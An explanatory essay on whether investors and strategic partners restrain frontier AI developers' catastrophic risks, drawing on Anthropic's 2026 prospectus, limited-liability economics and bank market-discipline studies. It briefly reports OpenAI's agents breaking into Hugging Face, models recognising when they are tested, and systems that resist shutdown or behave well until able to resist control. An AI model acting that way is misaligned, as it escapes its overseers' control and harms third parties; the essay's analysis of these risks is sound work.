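# Whether investors and strategic partners discipline the catastrophic risks taken by frontier AI developers

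## Who funds frontier AI developers, and what market discipline means

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training these models takes more computing power than most companies could buy with their own revenue, so developers rely on money from shareholders, state-owned funds, cloud and chip companies, and lenders. Market discipline is the pressure these funders put on a firm to limit its risks. They can charge more for their money, refuse to provide it, or use the rights that come with it. Most research on market discipline concerns banks, whose regulators have long hoped that investors would help supervise them. It is much less clear whether similar pressure restrains AI developers from taking catastrophic risks.

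Frontier AI developers now warn of catastrophe in the documents they use to raise money. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the document a company gives the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. The company stated in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic "is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI". Investors still put $107.3 billion into the sale by the time the shares began trading on 19 November, including $26 billion from chip and cloud companies, according to The Tech Portal. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March. In the autumn, a few months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it raised about $11 billion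 more as the first part of a new round, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that building reliable and secure AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, took the opposite view. Developers could earn trillions from AI that automates the economy, the participant wrote, but would not be liable for other people's deaths if they lost control of it: "privatized profits but socialized harms". This is one participant's comment, not a finding of the survey, but it points to a weakness in Anthropic's argument. Customers will pay for a model that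 doesn't delete their files, but they don't choose a subscription because it slightly lowers the odds of an engineered pandemic.

### Which risks count as catastrophic

A catastrophic risk here is the chance that AI causes or helps to cause mass death, or damage so widespread that no company could pay for it. Several risks in Anthropic's filing could qualify: people using its models to develop weapons, large cyberattacks, and systems that act on their own and resist shutdown. These are tail risks, meaning small probabilities of very large losses. Most of the loss would be third-party harm, meaning harm to people who are not the firm's owners, lenders or customers.

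The company and the people who financed it bear the losses from ordinary business risks. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* includes examples such as a break in the supply of chips from Taiwan, and revenue that grows too slowly to cover fixed computing costs, which could lead to default on financing agreements. Lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation are also ordinary business risks.

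In practice the two kinds overlap, as the filing shows by presenting catastrophe as a threat to revenue. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and that the resulting increase in safety incidents, regulatory intervention or reputational harm "could adversely affect our business", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to everyone else. This is a little unfair to Anthropic, since the risk section of an S-1 exists to tell buyers what could hurt their investment, but it is still a fair description of what investors get to read. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, goes further and thinks the company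 played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

Investors can therefore react to safety news for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate issue was what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to scale (*Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). If a share price drops after an AI system misbehaves, the sellers may fear lost contracts or a new law without having any view on the odds of disaster.

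### Who supplies the money

Companies raise outside money in two basic ways, by selling shares and by selling bonds. A share is part ownership of the company. Shareholders receive no fixed payment and can gain without limit if the company does well, but they can lose no more than they paid, a rule called limited liability. A bond is a tradable piece of a loan. Bondholders collect fixed interest, get the principal back on a set date, and are paid before shareholders if the company fails.

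Shareholders may welcome a riskier strategy if the expected return makes up for it, while bondholders gain nothing from a big success and mostly want the firm not to default. To measure how often these interests conflict, Bliss and Flannery (2000), in *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies*, studied 107 American banking groups from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. After subtracting the movement of the wider market, they found that a group's shares and bonds moved in opposite directions in 45% of quarters. They note that the term "market discipline" leaves open which market is meant.

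AI developers draw funding from a wider group than shareholders and bondholders. The venture firm Sequoia Capital and the Abu Dhabi state investor MGX joined OpenAI's autumn funding round, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Amazon is a strategic partner, meaning an investor that also does business with the developer, and that business can be comparable in size to the investment. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the listing price. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Amazon also committed $50 billion to OpenAI.

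Lenders are harder to identify. Anthropic has issued convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can turn into shares. As the company's value rose sharply, so did the value of what it owed the noteholders. Changes in the value of the notes and related derivatives account for $113.2 billion of its $132.9 billion accumulated deficit, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Mowshowitz regards the notes as effectively converted already. Noteholders gain when the company's value rises, so they have less reason than ordinary bondholders to be cautious.

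| Financier | Example | What it earns | Lever it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture and growth funds | Sequoia Capital (OpenAI) | Growth in the value of its shares, until a sale or listing | Staying out of the next round; terms it negotiates before paying |
| Sovereign funds | MGX of Abu Dhabi (OpenAI) | Growth in share value, and sometimes a footing for its country in the industry | Sums that few others can replace |
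| Strategic partners | Amazon (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Growth in share value, plus the developer's spending on cloud or chips | Supply of computing power |
| Public shareholders | Buyers of Anthropic's Class A shares | Growth in the share price | Selling; voting, where votes count |
| Lenders | Holders of Anthropic's convertible notes | Interest, or shares on conversion | Covenants; refusing to lend again |

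A covenant is a promise in a loan contract that gives the lender rights, such as early repayment, if the borrower breaks it. Voting gives investors less influence than one might expect. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that one class of the company's shares carries no votes and that its holders are "primarily strategic business partners".

Funding also depends on whether the developer is independent or part of a larger company. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent and raise money in their own names, so their investors get a claim on an AI developer and little else. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Meta builds its models in-house, and xAI is part of SpaceX, a rocket company that went public in June 2026. These developers are funded from the parent's profits or from shares and bonds the parent sells. Google, for instance, announced plans to raise $80 billion for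 its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

Investors who dislike the risks that DeepMind takes can only sell their shares in Alphabet, which also means giving up their stake in its search, advertising and cloud businesses. The Saudi company Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026. After xAI's merger with SpaceX, Nairametrics expected that stake to turn into SpaceX shares, which would also expose Humain to the rocket business. Risk disclosure may also be less thorough when the developer is part of a larger company. By the count in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, SpaceX gave about 38 of its prospectus's 277 pages to risks of every kind, against Anthropic's 93 of 335, though page counts are a crude measure. However, a large parent has other businesses to protect, which could make its managers more careful.

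Frontier AI developers are not fully independent of one another. Alphabet owns DeepMind and also holds a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. Anthropic has promised to pay xAI's parent up to $120.5 billion for computing power, according to the Hindustan Times. Alphabet, as an investor, and xAI's parent, as a supplier, both earn money when their competitor Anthropic grows.

### Monitoring and influence

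Malcolm Knight, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, gave the standard account of market discipline. Knight (2003), in *Three observations on market discipline*, said that market forces can "raise the cost or restrict the volume of funding" for activities whose returns do not justify their risks. His predecessor, Crockett (2001), in *Market discipline and financial stability*, used the term more broadly, for every kind of governance in a free-market economy short of direct government intervention. The narrower sense, pressure from those who finance the firm, is more useful for asking what investors do.

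Bliss and Flannery divide market discipline into monitoring and influence. Monitoring means that investors understand changes in a firm's condition and that its share and bond prices promptly reflect this understanding. Influence means that the firm's managers then act to reverse the damage. Monitoring can occur without influence, so evidence of the first isn't evidence of the second. If a developer's shares fall after a safety lapse, investors have noticed something, but they have disciplined the developer only if it responds to the fall, for example by delaying a model. The pressure also comes only from falling prices, from which managers can infer that investors want a change.

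Researchers look for monitoring in three kinds of price. One is the valuation, the price that investors put on the whole company. Investors who fear a risk can charge for it by insisting on a lower valuation, which makes the existing owners give up more of the company for each dollar raised. In OpenAI's early 2026 round, investors valued the company at $730 billion before adding $122 billion, so they received about 14% of a company now valued at $852 billion. Had they valued it at half as much beforehand, the same $122 billion would have bought a quarter of the company.

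Lenders and bond investors charge for risk through the spread, the interest a borrower pays above a safe rate. If the US government borrows at 4% and a company at 6%, the spread is two percentage points, or $200 million a year on a $10 billion loan. If a lender thought the yearly chance of losing the whole loan had risen by one percentage point, it would ask for roughly one point more in interest.

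For shares that trade every day, researchers use event studies, which test how a price moved around a piece of news. Suppose a company's shares fall 5% on the day of a scandal while the whole market falls 2%. The simplest method subtracts the market's fall from the company's, which gives an abnormal return of minus 3%. A better method also accounts for how much the share usually moves with the market. If it tends to move one and a half times as far, we would expect a 3% fall, so the abnormal return is only minus 2%. Bliss and Flannery computed returns both ways, using a sixty-month window to estimate how the share usually moves, and the choice of method made no difference to their results. Event studies measure only the reaction to unexpected news, because the price will already have moved if investors expected it.

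### Four conditions

People who invoke market discipline often leave the mechanism vague, a complaint that runs through *Inside the 'Black Box' of Market Discipline*, an article on banking. Crockett was more exact and named four prerequisites: investors need information, the ability to process it, the right incentives, and a mechanism for applying pressure. Bliss and Flannery add that managers must operate in the interests of the people who hold the firm's securities. For catastrophic AI risk the requirements come down to these:

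1. Exposure: the financier bears a real part of the loss.
2. Visibility: the financier can see the risk.
3. Pricing: the financier charges more, or withholds money, because of that risk.
4. Response: the developer changes its conduct as a result.

Monitoring consists of visibility and pricing, and influence is response. Exposure comes first because it supplies the motive for the others. Even in banking, exposure is in doubt. A bank's bondholders stand to lose money if the bank fails, but those who lend to the largest banks may expect the state to step in (an implicit guarantee), and then they have little reason to watch the risk. Financiers of AI developers have a further reason to feel safe, since the victims of a catastrophe would mostly be people with no ties to the company. Insurers can't be relied on to fill the gap either. CBS News quotes Anthropic's warning that the insurance industry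 as a whole might lack the capacity to cover such an incident. If any one condition fails, the others have no effect.

It is already doubtful that investors can see the risks clearly. Anthropic's prospectus calls its safety work "resource-intensive" but gives no figure for it, the Hindustan Times notes, although the company had said separately that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety in one sample week in July. Anthropic also concedes that its models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits its ability to judge how safe they are. An outside investor can hardly know more about the risk than the developer does. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues for using insurance, audits and investors' due diligence to govern AI, and treats standardised disclosure as the foundation for all three. Disclosure would let investors compare developers, but it would not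 reveal risks the developers themselves have missed.

Investors have pushed back on price. OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion and had to settle for a smaller round at $1.25 trillion. But Nairametrics reports that the worry was whether the industry's infrastructure spending could last, which is a business risk. Crockett argued that markets are fairly good at ranking borrowers against one another and much worse at judging dangers to the whole economy, partly because investors look only a short way ahead. An AI catastrophe would be such a danger, so his argument gives a reason to expect investors to respond more to business risks than to catastrophic ones.

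How a developer responds to its financiers depends on how badly it needs them. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, a 2024 essay from a training programme for AI safety researchers, raises the possibility that developers have largely freed themselves from investors, in which case investors' wishes matter little. A commenter replied that informal power matters more than formal rights. He recalled that during OpenAI's leadership crisis of 2023, Microsoft had no formal control over the company but could credibly threaten to hire away its staff. In June 2026 Anthropic still held in cash about 80% of the $141.1 billion it had ever raised, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, so it would not soon have been hurt if investors had refused it new money. But it has also committed itself to about $895 billion of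 purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal. Its cash covers the $69.8 billion due within twelve months. To pay the rest, it will need either much higher sales or more money from investors.

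## What shareholders lose in a catastrophe and what others lose

Shareholders have a financial reason to oppose a risk only if it threatens something they own, however much the developer depends on them. Limited liability caps their losses at what they invested, so they lose the same amount whether the company fails because nobody wanted its product or because its product helped someone start a pandemic. Economists studying how limited liability affects owners' choices looked first at the people who lend to companies and later at the people companies injure.

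### How limited liability moves risk onto other people

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, explained why companies issue both shares and debt in terms of the conflicts of interest that each creates. One of these conflicts is now called risk-shifting. Suppose a company owes lenders $80 million and must choose between two projects. The safe one pays $100 million for certain. The gamble pays $180 million or $20 million with equal odds, so it also pays $100 million on average. With the safe project, the lenders get $80 million and the shareholders keep $20 million. With the gamble, the shareholders get $100 million or nothing, and the lenders get $80 million or $20 million, so each group averages $50 million. The gamble therefore moves an average of $30 million from lenders to shareholders without creating any wealth.

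Lenders can anticipate that an owner with little at stake will take more risk. Jensen and Meckling observe that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in $10,000, because the owner would have every reason to gamble with the lenders' money. They write that limited liability doesn't remove the risk of a company's failure but "merely shifts it" to creditors, who accept it in return for higher interest.

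Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, rest much of their argument on a difference between lenders and accident victims. Lenders can look at a company's assets and set their terms accordingly, but victims can't check beforehand whether the company could compensate them, let alone ask for payment in advance. A dangerous company can therefore be a good investment even when society would be better off without it, and too much money flows into hazardous industries.

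The law's usual remedy is to let victims sue, but a company can pay only what it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that an injurer whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause can have too little incentive to prevent that harm. An injurer with $30,000 loses the same amount whether the judgment is for $30,000 or $100,000. Suppose a $5,000 precaution would lower the chance of a $100,000 accident by ten percentage points. The precaution is worth buying because it prevents $10,000 of expected harm, but the injurer won't buy it because it reduces the injurer's own expected loss by only $3,000.

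Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, H the harm and y the injurer's assets, where y is less than H. The socially optimal x minimises x + p(x)H. An injurer that is liable for any harm it causes, but has only y to pay with, roughly minimises x + p(x)y instead, so it takes too little care. It will also take up activities that it should leave alone. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant which could cause billions in losses. The injurer also won't want to insure fully. If an injurer with $30,000 in assets bought a $100,000 policy, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne.

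Shavell found that the problem is milder when the law makes injurers pay only if they were negligent. A company can then escape liability by taking proper care, which may be worth doing even if its assets fall somewhat short of the harm it could cause. But this requires a court to know what proper care is. A court can consult decades of engineering practice for a nuclear plant, but it would have much less to consult for a model more capable than any before it.

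There is good evidence that companies respond to these incentives. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up after a bankrupt subsidiary. Courts in some regions already applied a narrow rule, so the decision changed the law mainly for plants elsewhere. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared the two groups and found that toxic emissions rose 5% to 9% at plants whose parents had gained protection. Output and employment barely changed, but the plants cut back by 15% to 17% on improvements to their production processes that reduce pollution. The parents with most to gain earned abnormal returns of about 1% around the court's hearing of the case. Landfill pollution is very different from mass death, and a parent controls its subsidiary far more closely than an ordinary shareholder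 controls Anthropic. The finding fits best where a larger company owns the developer, as with DeepMind and xAI, and keeps it legally separate.

### A worked example

The gap between private and social incentives is easy to calculate for a single decision. Suppose a developer worth V = $1,000 billion is considering releasing its next model sooner, with less testing. If all goes well, the faster release adds g = 5% to the company's value. It also adds a probability p of a disaster that destroys the company and does H = $10,000 billion of harm to other people. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has a reliable estimate of p.

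Shareholders gain on average from the faster release if (1 − p)(1 + g)V is more than V, which means that p must be below g/(1 + g), or 4.8%. Society also bears the harm H, so it gains on average only if (1 − p)(1 + g)V − pH is more than V, which means that p must be below gV/((1 + g)V + H), or 0.45%. If p is between these thresholds, the faster release makes shareholders richer and society worse off on average.

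| | If all goes well | If disaster strikes | Average at p = 1% | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +$50bn | −$1,000bn | +$39.5bn | 4.8% |
| Everyone else | $0 | −$10,000bn | −$100bn | 0% |
| Society as a whole | +$50bn | −$11,000bn | −$60.5bn | 0.45% |

Lawsuits wouldn't close the gap between shareholders' losses and other people's, because shareholders would already have lost everything when the company failed. Victims would collect little, because most of a developer's value lies in expected future profits, which would disappear with the company. Anthropic's cash in June 2026, about $113 billion, would cover roughly 1% of the harm in the example, and its suppliers and lenders would also have claims on that money.

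The example is unfair to the developer because it assumes that nobody else gains if all goes well. Customers usually value a product at more than they pay for it, and an AI system that speeds up medical research could do a great deal of good that never reaches the developer's accounts. If the faster release brought other people $500 billion of benefits, ten times what it brings shareholders, society's threshold would rise to 4.8% and the conflict would disappear. This objection is serious, but only the benefits of having the model sooner count. If the alternative is a release six months later after more tests, most of the medical research still happens, and getting the benefits earlier doesn't reduce H.

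### Owners who hold the whole market

Many shareholders own a slice of nearly everything, and the argument for trusting them to limit catastrophic risks is that they also own shares in the companies that would be harmed. Large index funds and pension funds are the usual examples of these "universal owners". *Externalities and the Common Owner* (Condon, 2021) makes this argument about climate change. In Condon's hypothetical, the fund manager BlackRock forces Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%, and their share prices fall by 20%. BlackRock loses $6.3 billion on the two companies but avoids $9.7 billion of climate damage to the rest of its portfolio. Condon acknowledges that the calculation is oversimplified. She also notes that by 2019, 360 institutions managing $34 trillion had pledged to press companies for emissions targets.

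In some ways the argument suits AI better than oil, because one developer might cause an entire disaster, whereas two oil companies produce a small part of the world's emissions. Restraining that developer could therefore protect the whole portfolio. In the worked example, if a universal owner holds the same fraction of every listed company and a fifth of the harm shows up as lower share prices elsewhere, its break-even p is about 1.6%. That is much stricter than 4.8%, but still more than three times society's 0.45%.

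Shareholders' losses still fall short of society's because a portfolio contains only part of what a disaster destroys. Deaths affect share prices only through lost workers and customers. Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, similarly argues that index funds have weak incentives to push hard for emissions cuts because they bear only a fraction of the social cost of climate change. He adds that most large emitters are private or have a controlling shareholder, which leaves index funds little room to act. OpenAI is also still private. Tallarita concludes that we should have "very modest expectations" of these owners, and Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, likewise doubts that portfolio-focused campaigns would be profitable for investors in practice.

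Universal owners also act through fund managers, whose interests differ from those of the savers they invest for. Clients commonly judge a manager against a benchmark, such as a stock-market index. If a disaster takes 20% off every share, the fund and the benchmark fall together and the manager looks no worse. If the manager avoids a developer whose shares then rise, the fund lags behind. Comparison with a benchmark therefore leaves out the market-wide loss that was supposed to make a universal owner careful. Tallarita also notes that one firm runs dozens of funds with conflicting interests. Investors in a technology fund and in a broad pension fund would want different things from an AI developer, and the same manager may be voting for both funds.

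Investors also have an incentive to free-ride, because one who pays for a campaign to slow a developer down bears its full cost while every other owner of the market shares the benefit. Condon's example still holds, because BlackRock is big enough for its own share of the benefit to exceed its loss, but few investors are that big. Companies that might choose restraint face the same problem. Tallarita explains in ProMarket (2022) that a company that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost while most of the benefit goes to others.

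### Regulation and lost customers

Accidents short of a catastrophe can also hurt shareholders. A developer whose model caused a serious cyberattack could lose corporate customers, face years of lawsuits, or prompt governments to restrict the technology. Suppose the faster release also carries a 20% chance of such an accident, which would take $100 billion off the company's value. The expected cost is $20 billion, which lowers the highest p that shareholders would accept from 4.8% to about 2.9%. The risk of such accidents is probably the strongest financial reason for a developer that depends on business customers to be careful.

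However, much of the penalty would fall on competitors. If an accident at one of five equal-sized developers leads to rules that cost the industry $500 billion, the developer at fault loses $100 billion and its four rivals lose $400 billion. Each company therefore has too little reason to prevent an accident that would damage all of them. Because a careful company can lose money from a careless one's accident, its shareholders might sensibly want the government to impose safety rules on everyone. Losing customers is a sharper penalty for the developer at fault, because customers can move to a rival as long as the rival keeps its reputation.

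Neither threat adds to what shareholders lose in a catastrophe, since in the example the disaster has already taken all of V. The threats work only if the developer is first punished for smaller accidents caused by the same carelessness that would later lead to a disaster. A developer that tests badly for cyber misuse may well test badly for weapons too. But a model that behaves well until it is capable enough to resist control would give shareholders no such warning. The incidents so far may also have been too mild for investors to punish, since OpenAI still raised more money after the Hugging Face break-in.

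### Founders and staff

The people who run a developer often have most of their wealth in it and can't spread their risk as an index fund can, which ought to make them more cautious than other shareholders. In the worked example, a founder with 90% of her wealth in the company would accept the faster release only if p were below about 1.9%. This assumes that she cares equally about each doubling of her wealth, a common way for economists to model dislike of risk. She and her family could also be among the victims.

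Hansmann and Kraakman thought it unlikely that managers' fear for their jobs would make them too careful. They argued that today's managers care about a harm that might bankrupt the company in ten or twenty years only if it affects the share price. This argument is weaker for AI than for asbestos, because staff at many AI developers expect dangerous capabilities within a few years. But share options encourage risk-taking, because they gain value when the share price rises and can't be worth less than nothing when it falls. In the pollution study, Akey and Appel found that the increase in emissions came from companies whose executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price.

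A founder may also believe that if she doesn't build a system, someone more reckless will. Slowing down then seems to mean losing her company without making her family much safer, so even a sincere fear of catastrophe becomes a reason to hurry.

### Competition and the reward for speed

The example so far has assumed that a slower release leaves the company's value unchanged, but with close rivals a delay can reduce it. Suppose customers and researchers would leave for a competitor, and a delay would shrink the company from $1,000 billion to $900 billion. Shareholders would then compare $900 billion with a possible $1,050 billion. The effective g is almost 17%, and they gain from speed as long as p is below 14%.

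Society gains much less from this race, because most of one developer's gain comes at the expense of others. If $40 billion of the original $50 billion is business taken from rivals, only $10 billion is new wealth, and society's threshold falls from 0.45% to about 0.09%. Competition therefore raises the risk that shareholders will accept and lowers the risk that is worth taking for society. An investor who owned equal shares of every developer would gain nothing from customers switching between them and would have less reason to want a race. Alphabet, which owns DeepMind and part of Anthropic, is partly in this position, though it still earns more when customers choose its own models.

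Rivals also weaken the case for restraint by any one company. If another developer would release a similar model anyway, holding back might lower the world's risk only a little, while the company's shareholders would bear the whole cost of the delay and still be exposed to any accident the other developer caused.

### A disaster that kills everyone

In all these versions, shareholders survive the disaster and bear their losses. If the disaster would kill everyone, an investor who cared only about money she could spend would ignore that outcome, because every portfolio is equally worthless in it. She would count only the 5% gain if humanity survives, so the faster release would look profitable to her at any p below 100%, instead of only below 4.8%.

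Selling would not help her either, because an investor who sold her shares the day before extinction would end up like one who kept them. Someone who bet against the developer's shares could not collect after extinction, so even investors convinced of the danger have no financial reason to push the price down unless they expect other people to become frightened first. They do have a non-financial reason to want the developer to slow down, and they could vote, lobby or refuse to fund it. But one small investor's refusal would hardly change p, and she would give up the return. The fear of extinction might still affect interest rates, because people who expect to die soon have less reason to save.

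## Whether investors saw and priced bank risk before and after 2008

Investors who could lose money in a disaster may still fail to foresee it, or may recognize the risk and not demand a higher return for bearing it. Economists have tested investors' monitoring most thoroughly in banking, partly because large banks publish regular accounts and their bonds trade often.

### Why researchers watched subordinated debt

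Government deposit insurance gives most depositors little reason to watch their bank, and shareholders may welcome extra risk. Researchers therefore looked at subordinated debt, bonds that a failed bank repays only after repaying its depositors and other lenders.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets. It owes $90 billion to depositors and ordinary lenders and $4 billion to subordinated bondholders, which leaves $6 billion for the shareholders. If the assets lose $8 billion, the shareholders lose everything and the subordinated bondholders lose half their money. If the assets gain $8 billion, the bondholders still get only their usual interest, so they should ask for a higher spread if the bank takes more risk. Some economists wanted the law to require large banks to issue such debt, so that bank supervisors could use the spread as a warning.

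### Continental Illinois

The first tests found almost no sign that these bondholders cared about risk, probably because of the rescue of Continental Illinois, a large US bank that nearly collapsed in 1984. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) bought $1 billion of preferred stock in the bank's parent company, which passed the money on to the bank. Because the rescue went through the parent, it protected the parent's bondholders as well as the depositors. In the same year the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, named 11 banks as too big to fail. Bondholders of the largest banks now had good reason to rely on an implicit guarantee.

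Flannery and Sorescu (1996), in *Evidence of Bank Market Discipline in Subordinated Debenture Yields*, studied the bonds of major US banks from 1983 to 1991. They found no significant link up to 1988 between the spread on a bank's bonds and the risk visible in its accounts. By the end of the period, after the government had become less willing to absorb private losses when a bank failed, spreads did reflect the risks of individual banks. The researchers concluded that investors could tell risky banks from safe ones and had responded rationally to the change in policy, but that this did not establish that market discipline could control banks.

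The timing fits their explanation, but several large banks also got into serious trouble around 1990, which would have made differences between banks easier to detect. Sironi (2001), in *Testing for Market Discipline in the European Banking Industry*, found similar evidence in Europe, where subordinated spreads became more sensitive to risk during the 1990s. He used ratings that exclude any expected government support and so measure only a bank's own strength.

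Morgan and Stiroh (2005) disagreed about the largest American banks. They found that the link between spread and risk was weaker for the 11 banks that the Comptroller had named than for others, according to *The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2022). It was still weak for those 11 banks in the 1990s, even after Congress passed a law in 1991 meant to limit rescues. Both results could be right if spreads became more sensitive to risk at the average bank while investors still expected rescues for the biggest.

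### How a guarantee hides risk

A guarantee lowers the spread, and it also makes the spread respond less to risk. Let p be the chance that the bank defaults in a given year, L the share of the loan that creditors lose if nobody helps, and G the chance that the government rescues them in full. The extra interest that covers their expected loss is then roughly

s = p × (1 − G) × L.

Traders quote spreads in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. If creditors would lose half their money without a rescue, the formula gives these spreads:

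| Chance of rescue (G) | Spread if p = 1% | Spread if p = 2% | Extra charge for doubling the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 basis points | 100 basis points | 50 basis points |
| 80% | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 87% | 6.5 | 13 | 6.5 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

On a $10 billion loan, a bank with no guarantee would pay an extra $50 million a year if it doubled its risk of default. With a 95% chance of rescue, it would pay an extra $2.5 million, which its managers might not notice. Acharya and colleagues also prove, in a fuller model of corporate debt, that a higher chance of rescue makes the spread respond less to both the bank's borrowing and the riskiness of its assets.

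The guarantee is hard to measure because, under the formula, a spread of 5 basis points could belong to a risky bank that the government will probably rescue or to a very safe bank that it won't. Researchers therefore need a measure of default risk that doesn't come from the price of the debt. They usually start with the bank's share price, because shareholders own whatever remains after the debts and normally lose their money in a failure even if the government saves the creditors. From the level and volatility of the share price, they can estimate the bank's "distance to default", roughly the number of standard deviations by which its assets would have to fall before it could not cover its debts.

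This measure is also imperfect, because expected support may raise and steady the share price, making the bank look safer than it is. Credit ratings partly avoid this problem, because some agencies grade a bank's own strength separately from the outside support it can expect. Barth and Schnabel (2015), in *Implicit guarantees and market discipline*, combined these two grades with the cost of insuring banks' debt and confirmed that expected support made borrowing cheaper.

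### The years before the crisis

The most important test came just before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when large banks were taking on risks that would soon ruin several of them. By then investors could also trade credit default swaps, in which the buyer pays a yearly fee and the seller covers the loss on a loan if the borrower defaults. This fee is also a spread, and it should rise when traders think default is more likely.

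Flannery, Houston and Partnoy (2010), in *Credit Default Swap Spreads as Viable Substitutes for Credit Ratings*, tracked the swap spreads of 15 large financial institutions from 2006 to 2009. The spreads incorporated new information about as fast as share prices did, and much faster than the rating agencies changed their grades. But Flannery and colleagues found that the spreads did not reflect the risks that were accumulating before 2007. From the summer of 2007 at the latest, the spreads moved quickly as bad news came out. These investors reacted well to banks' disclosures but were poor at discovering undisclosed information. The sample slightly exaggerates this failure because it consists of institutions that turned out to be prominent in the crisis.

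The two main explanations for the calm before 2007 have different implications for monitoring. The first is that investors expected the government to rescue the largest firms. The finance professor Duffie wrote in a Hoover Institution working paper that creditors competed to lend to these firms at "razor thin credit spreads" because they seemed to believe that the government would not let them fail. On this account, investors may have understood the risk but expected somebody else to pay for it.

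Min (2015), in *Understanding the Failures of Market Discipline*, finds this explanation inadequate. He argues that expected rescues should have dampened the warning signs without removing them, and cannot explain why markets became so sensitive to risk so suddenly in July 2007. The table above provides a partial answer to these objections. With a 95% chance of rescue, even a doubling of default risk adds too little to the spread to be noticed among ordinary price movements, but a much larger jump in risk would show.

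The guarantee explanation is harder to apply to investment banks, because their creditors had less reason to count on a rescue. Before it helped to rescue Bear Stearns in March 2008, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had not directly supported a firm other than a commercial bank since the Great Depression.

The second explanation is that investors underestimated the danger. Shareholders provide the better test of this because they can't usually expect a rescue to cover their losses. *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk* (Baron and Xiong, 2017) studied bank shares in 20 developed economies from 1920 to 2012 and found that a rapid expansion of bank lending made a later crash in bank shares more likely. Average returns on the shares were also lower over the next one to three years. If shareholders had recognised the risk, they would have paid less for the shares during the boom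 and so earned more on average afterwards. After the largest expansions, those above the 95th percentile, bank shares were predicted to earn 37.3% less than a safe investment over the following three years.

The guarantee does not easily explain this result. An implicit guarantee can make a bank's shares more valuable by letting the bank borrow cheaply, but investors who price that benefit correctly should still expect to earn at least the safe rate. High share prices across the whole market don't fully explain it either, because Baron and Xiong found that lending growth predicted poor returns separately from the dividend yield, a common gauge of how expensive shares are. However, there were few of these booms, and the worst crashes hit many countries at once, so the evidence is weaker than 93 years of data from 20 countries would suggest.

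Both explanations are probably partly right. The guarantee explains the low spreads of the biggest commercial banks well, but shareholders' losses show that people with their own money at risk also missed the danger. Removing the guarantee would therefore solve only part of the problem.

### Whether the largest banks' spreads track risk after 2008

After the crisis, governments tried to make creditors bear more of the losses. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed the FDIC to take over the parent company of a failing financial group, impose losses on particular creditors and keep the subsidiaries running. If investors believed this would happen, the spreads of the largest institutions should have become more sensitive to risk.

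Acharya and colleagues tested whether investors priced risk, using data from 1990 to 2020 on unsecured US bonds issued by 399 financial institutions and about 1,800 other companies. They counted an institution as large if it was in the top tenth by assets in a given year, and measured risk mainly by distance to default. From 1990 to 2011, a 10% increase in risk raised spreads by 4.6% at the average institution but only 0.85% at large ones. Large companies outside finance had no such advantage over smaller ones, so size alone can't explain the difference. From 2012 to 2020, the gap between large and small institutions disappeared.

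The results depend heavily on the years studied. In an earlier version of the paper, with data ending in 2012, Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2016) reported that spreads were sensitive to risk at most institutions but not at the largest. In slides for another early version, Acharya and colleagues stated that passing Dodd-Frank had not ended expectations of support. The law came into force in stages, so investors may have waited to see whether regulators would use it. Banks also had more capital and lower earnings after the crisis, which the 2022 paper acknowledges could affect the comparison.

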